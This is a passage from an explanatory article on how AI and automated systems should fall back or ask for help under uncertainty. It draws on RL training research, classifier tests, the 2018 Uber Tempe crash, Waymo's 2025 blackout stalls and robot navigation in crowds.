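The real people surveyed must represent the population the developers care about. If busy people ignored the survey, the correction will be right for people who aren't busy. Wei and Zhu also warn that the correction can become unstable in small groups, where simulators tend to be least accurate and developers most want help. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) already applies prediction-powered inference to surveys simulated by language models. But the method corrects averages, so the scheduling assistant can't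 use it to determine whether a particular colleague is free on Thursday evening.

### Training a model to fall back

Developers can also try to train a model to recognise when it should fall back. Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages falling back, because if only a correct answer earns a reward, a guess with a 1% chance of success earns more reward on average than giving up.

An obvious remedy is to reward success with 1, an error with 0 and a fallback with a value f between the two. A model that maximises its average reward should then attempt a task only if its chance of success is above f. This is the act-or-ask rule on a different scale. With the scheduling assistant's numbers, f would be 0.99.

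Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this often fails in practice. They trained a small neural network to navigate mazes, where it could head for the goal or take an easy path to a safe square, which counted as a fallback. With f at 0.4, two standard training methods soon produced a network that went to the safe square every time.

A network can learn to always fall back because it is bad at a task before it is good at it. If it reaches the goal on 20% of attempts, it earns 0.2 on average by trying and 0.4 by falling back, so training pushes it to fall back. It then makes so few attempts that it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as a model settles on any single outcome. The results were also very sensitive to f, the reward for falling back. With one method,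 the network almost stopped using the fallback when f was 0.1, made limited progress at 0.2, and ended up always falling back at 0.3 and above.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − f) × log(probability of success) + f × log(1 − probability of error).

The logarithms give rare successes much more influence. Suppose that 32 attempts at a task produce 2 successes, 20 fallbacks and 10 errors, and that f is 0.4. A success counts 2.5 times as much as a fallback under the simple reward, and 17.5 times as much under GracefulRL, before a small smoothing adjustment. The few successes can then make the model more likely to attempt the task again.

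The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a model can choose only how often to attempt a task, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If p is at least f, the model should always try. If p is lower, it should never try under the simple reward, but should try a share (1 − f) / (1 − p) of the time under GracefulRL's objective. These attempts produce some successes, but also an error rate of up to 1 − f on tasks the model can barely do.

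The main test with language models used mathematics problems. Arora and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of f, adding an instruction to each problem on how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult US school competition, the most cautious setting (f = 0.8) reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the avoided errors had apparently been guesses.

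This is a large improvement, but the model still wasn't reliable when it chose to answer. It got at most 20.9% of the problems right without the caution, so it got at most 17.8% right with it. At least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, which is far too many for an assistant that needs to be right 99% of the time when it acts.

Rewarding the model for falling back helped it complete more games of Minesweeper, a puzzle in which one wrong move ends the game. With f at 0.5, the model completed 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model with no reward for falling back completed 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suspect that safer moves led to positions from which the puzzle was easier to finish.

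GracefulRL can still collapse into always falling back. In the mazes, with f at 0.8, this happened when each training step used 16 or 32 attempts at a maze, but not when it used 64. Setting f to 0.99 might require many more attempts per step, and nobody has reported trying it.

The tasks were mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper, where a program can check every result. Predictions of what a person would do are harder to score. To train a model this way, the scheduling assistant's developers would have to ask the user about a sample of the invitations the assistant didn't send, as with random checks.

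### Models that miss the fallback

Even a model that understands a request can fail to choose the fallback when the rules call for it. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Companies use them, for example, to send customers' requests to the right department, with "Other" as the fallback.

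Each test used the same input twice, with fifteen ordinary options and one fallback. In one version, the correct category was among the ordinary options. In the other, the researchers replaced it with an unrelated category, so the fallback became correct. They also worded the fallback in two equivalent ways, either listing the categories it covered or saying that it covered everything the other options didn't.

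One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 questions in a separate test. It chose the right category for 97.9% of these questions when that category was on the list, but when the category was removed and the correct answer was a fallback worded as "everything else", it chose the fallback for only 23.1%. For example, it could identify a question about how far it is from Denver to Aspen as a question about distance, but with distance removed from the list, it picked "mountain" instead of the fallback.

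Supplying the correct category didn't solve the problem. Given the correct category, another model, JevK5, made no mistakes when an ordinary option was correct. When the fallback was correct, JevK5 chose it in only 71.1% of cases with one wording and 14.8% with the other. Across four models and three datasets, the share of inputs handled correctly in all four versions ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%. Two of the datasets consist of requests to a bank or a digital assistant, so the task was close to predicting what a user wants.

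The researchers also tested a version of the act-or-ask rule. They gave each of four models the estimated quality of a fast answer and a slow one, along with the extra cost of the slow one, and asked it to choose. They then changed the weight given to the cost so that the other answer became the right choice. None of the models got both choices right for any input. When the researchers did the arithmetic first and supplied the results, two of the models got every pair right.

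This suggests keeping the fallback rule out of the model. In one test, Xie and colleagues had Intern-Decision name the category and used ordinary code to determine whether that category required the fallback. The share of questions handled correctly in both versions rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. The remaining errors came from wrong categories, which code can't fix. The scheduling assistant's developers could likewise have the model estimate p and use a program to compare it with 1 − c / (G + L).

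The models were small, at about 4 billion parameters in the main tests, and larger ones may follow such rules more reliably. One of the four already did well on some of the tests. But adding "ask the user" to a model's list of options does not guarantee that the model will choose it when it should.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe had several fallbacks, including a person in the driver's seat, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how all of them failed within six seconds.

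Each time the software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, the woman pushing a bicycle across the road, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and based its prediction on the new label. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, for instance, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The software therefore repeatedly discarded her steady movement across the road, which should have been the best clue to her path.

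When Uber's software couldn't tell what an object was, it treated the object as stationary. This was a poor fallback, because a cautious system would have responded to that uncertainty by allowing for more possible movements.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber's self-driving system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay because the software often raised false alarms, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, because its design didn't call for full braking when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

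Full braking would still have helped. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, and hit her at just under 40 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared for the last 23 metres would have slowed it to about 15 mph.

The delay also reversed the act-or-ask rule. With the earlier example's losses of 1 for braking unnecessarily and 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake whenever the risk of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. Waiting for more certainty makes sense only if the car can still avoid the collision afterwards. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have provided a backup, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the computer was driving.

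The only remaining fallback was the operator. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

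Handing over to a person works least well when the system seems most reliable. A person who would probably stay alert if they had to intervene once an hour may not if they have to intervene only once a month. A final alarm helps little, because a driver who has been looking away needs time to understand the situation before reacting.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. It also put a second person back in its test cars. Fortune reported Uber's estimate that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers had already studied the crash in detail when the company made this estimate. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, require companies testing automated driving systems to submit safety self-assessments,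 according to a letter from NHTSA (2020).

### The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco

Asking for help can fail even when the people who answer are attentive. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

In its account of the event, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car has to judge when the other drivers will let it go, and it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

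For example, suppose a company has 800 cars and enough staff to answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally sends one request an hour, about 13 arrive each minute and the staff can easily keep up. If a power cut means that each car can drive for only ten minutes between requests, the staff can keep only 400 cars moving at a time. The other 400 will be waiting, for an average of ten minutes each.

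The act-or-ask rule treats c as fixed, but here it depended on how many other cars were asking. A check that takes a few seconds on an ordinary day can take ten minutes and leave a road blocked when hundreds of cars need one. This is another case of correlated errors, because a single cause made many cars uncertain at once. Testing each car separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its remedy was to give all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and to improve its emergency procedures. Sharing this information makes sense because the requests had a common cause, so one piece of information could resolve many of them. But cars will also rely more on their own predictions of other drivers during an emergency, when people may behave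 unusually. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the checks for junctions where something besides the power cut looks wrong.

The scheduling assistant is less exposed to this kind of failure, because each copy asks its own user. It would face the same problem if a company sent all the doubtful invitations to one office manager.

### The robot that stops because every path looks unsafe

A system that stops too readily may never do its job, although stopping seems the safest fallback. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots that have to move through crowds. Once a crowd becomes dense enough, a typical planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes needless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

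When a robot is unsure what people will do, the mildest fallback is to allow for more possible behaviours, but this can force the robot into the most drastic fallback, which is to stop. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. The robot isn't sure where they will be in three seconds, so it reserves a strip 2 metres wide for each. Together the strips cover the whole corridor, so the robot stops.

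The usual response was to make the predictions more precise, or simply to limit how uncertain they could be. Trautman and Krause argue that this misses the main cause, which is that the robot predicts people's movements as if they wouldn't react to it. If two people walking side by side fill a corridor, a perfect forecast of where they would go without the robot still leaves no room for it. In reality, they would each move over a little.

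Their remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model starts with likely paths for each person and for the robot, then gives a low probability to any combination in which two of them come too close. In many of the combinations that remain likely, the people and the robot make room for each other. The robot follows its path from a likely combination.

Trautman and Krause tested the method on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. Its paths were about as good as the real pedestrians' paths, or better, while a planner that only limited its uncertainty was still far too cautious. But recorded pedestrians can't react to a robot, so the test couldn't show whether they would have made room for one.

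The remedy also carries the risk that Carroll and colleagues found in cooperative games, because a person looking at a phone may not step aside. The robot can limit this risk by moving forward slowly enough to stop and by checking whether the person has started to make room before it enters the gap.
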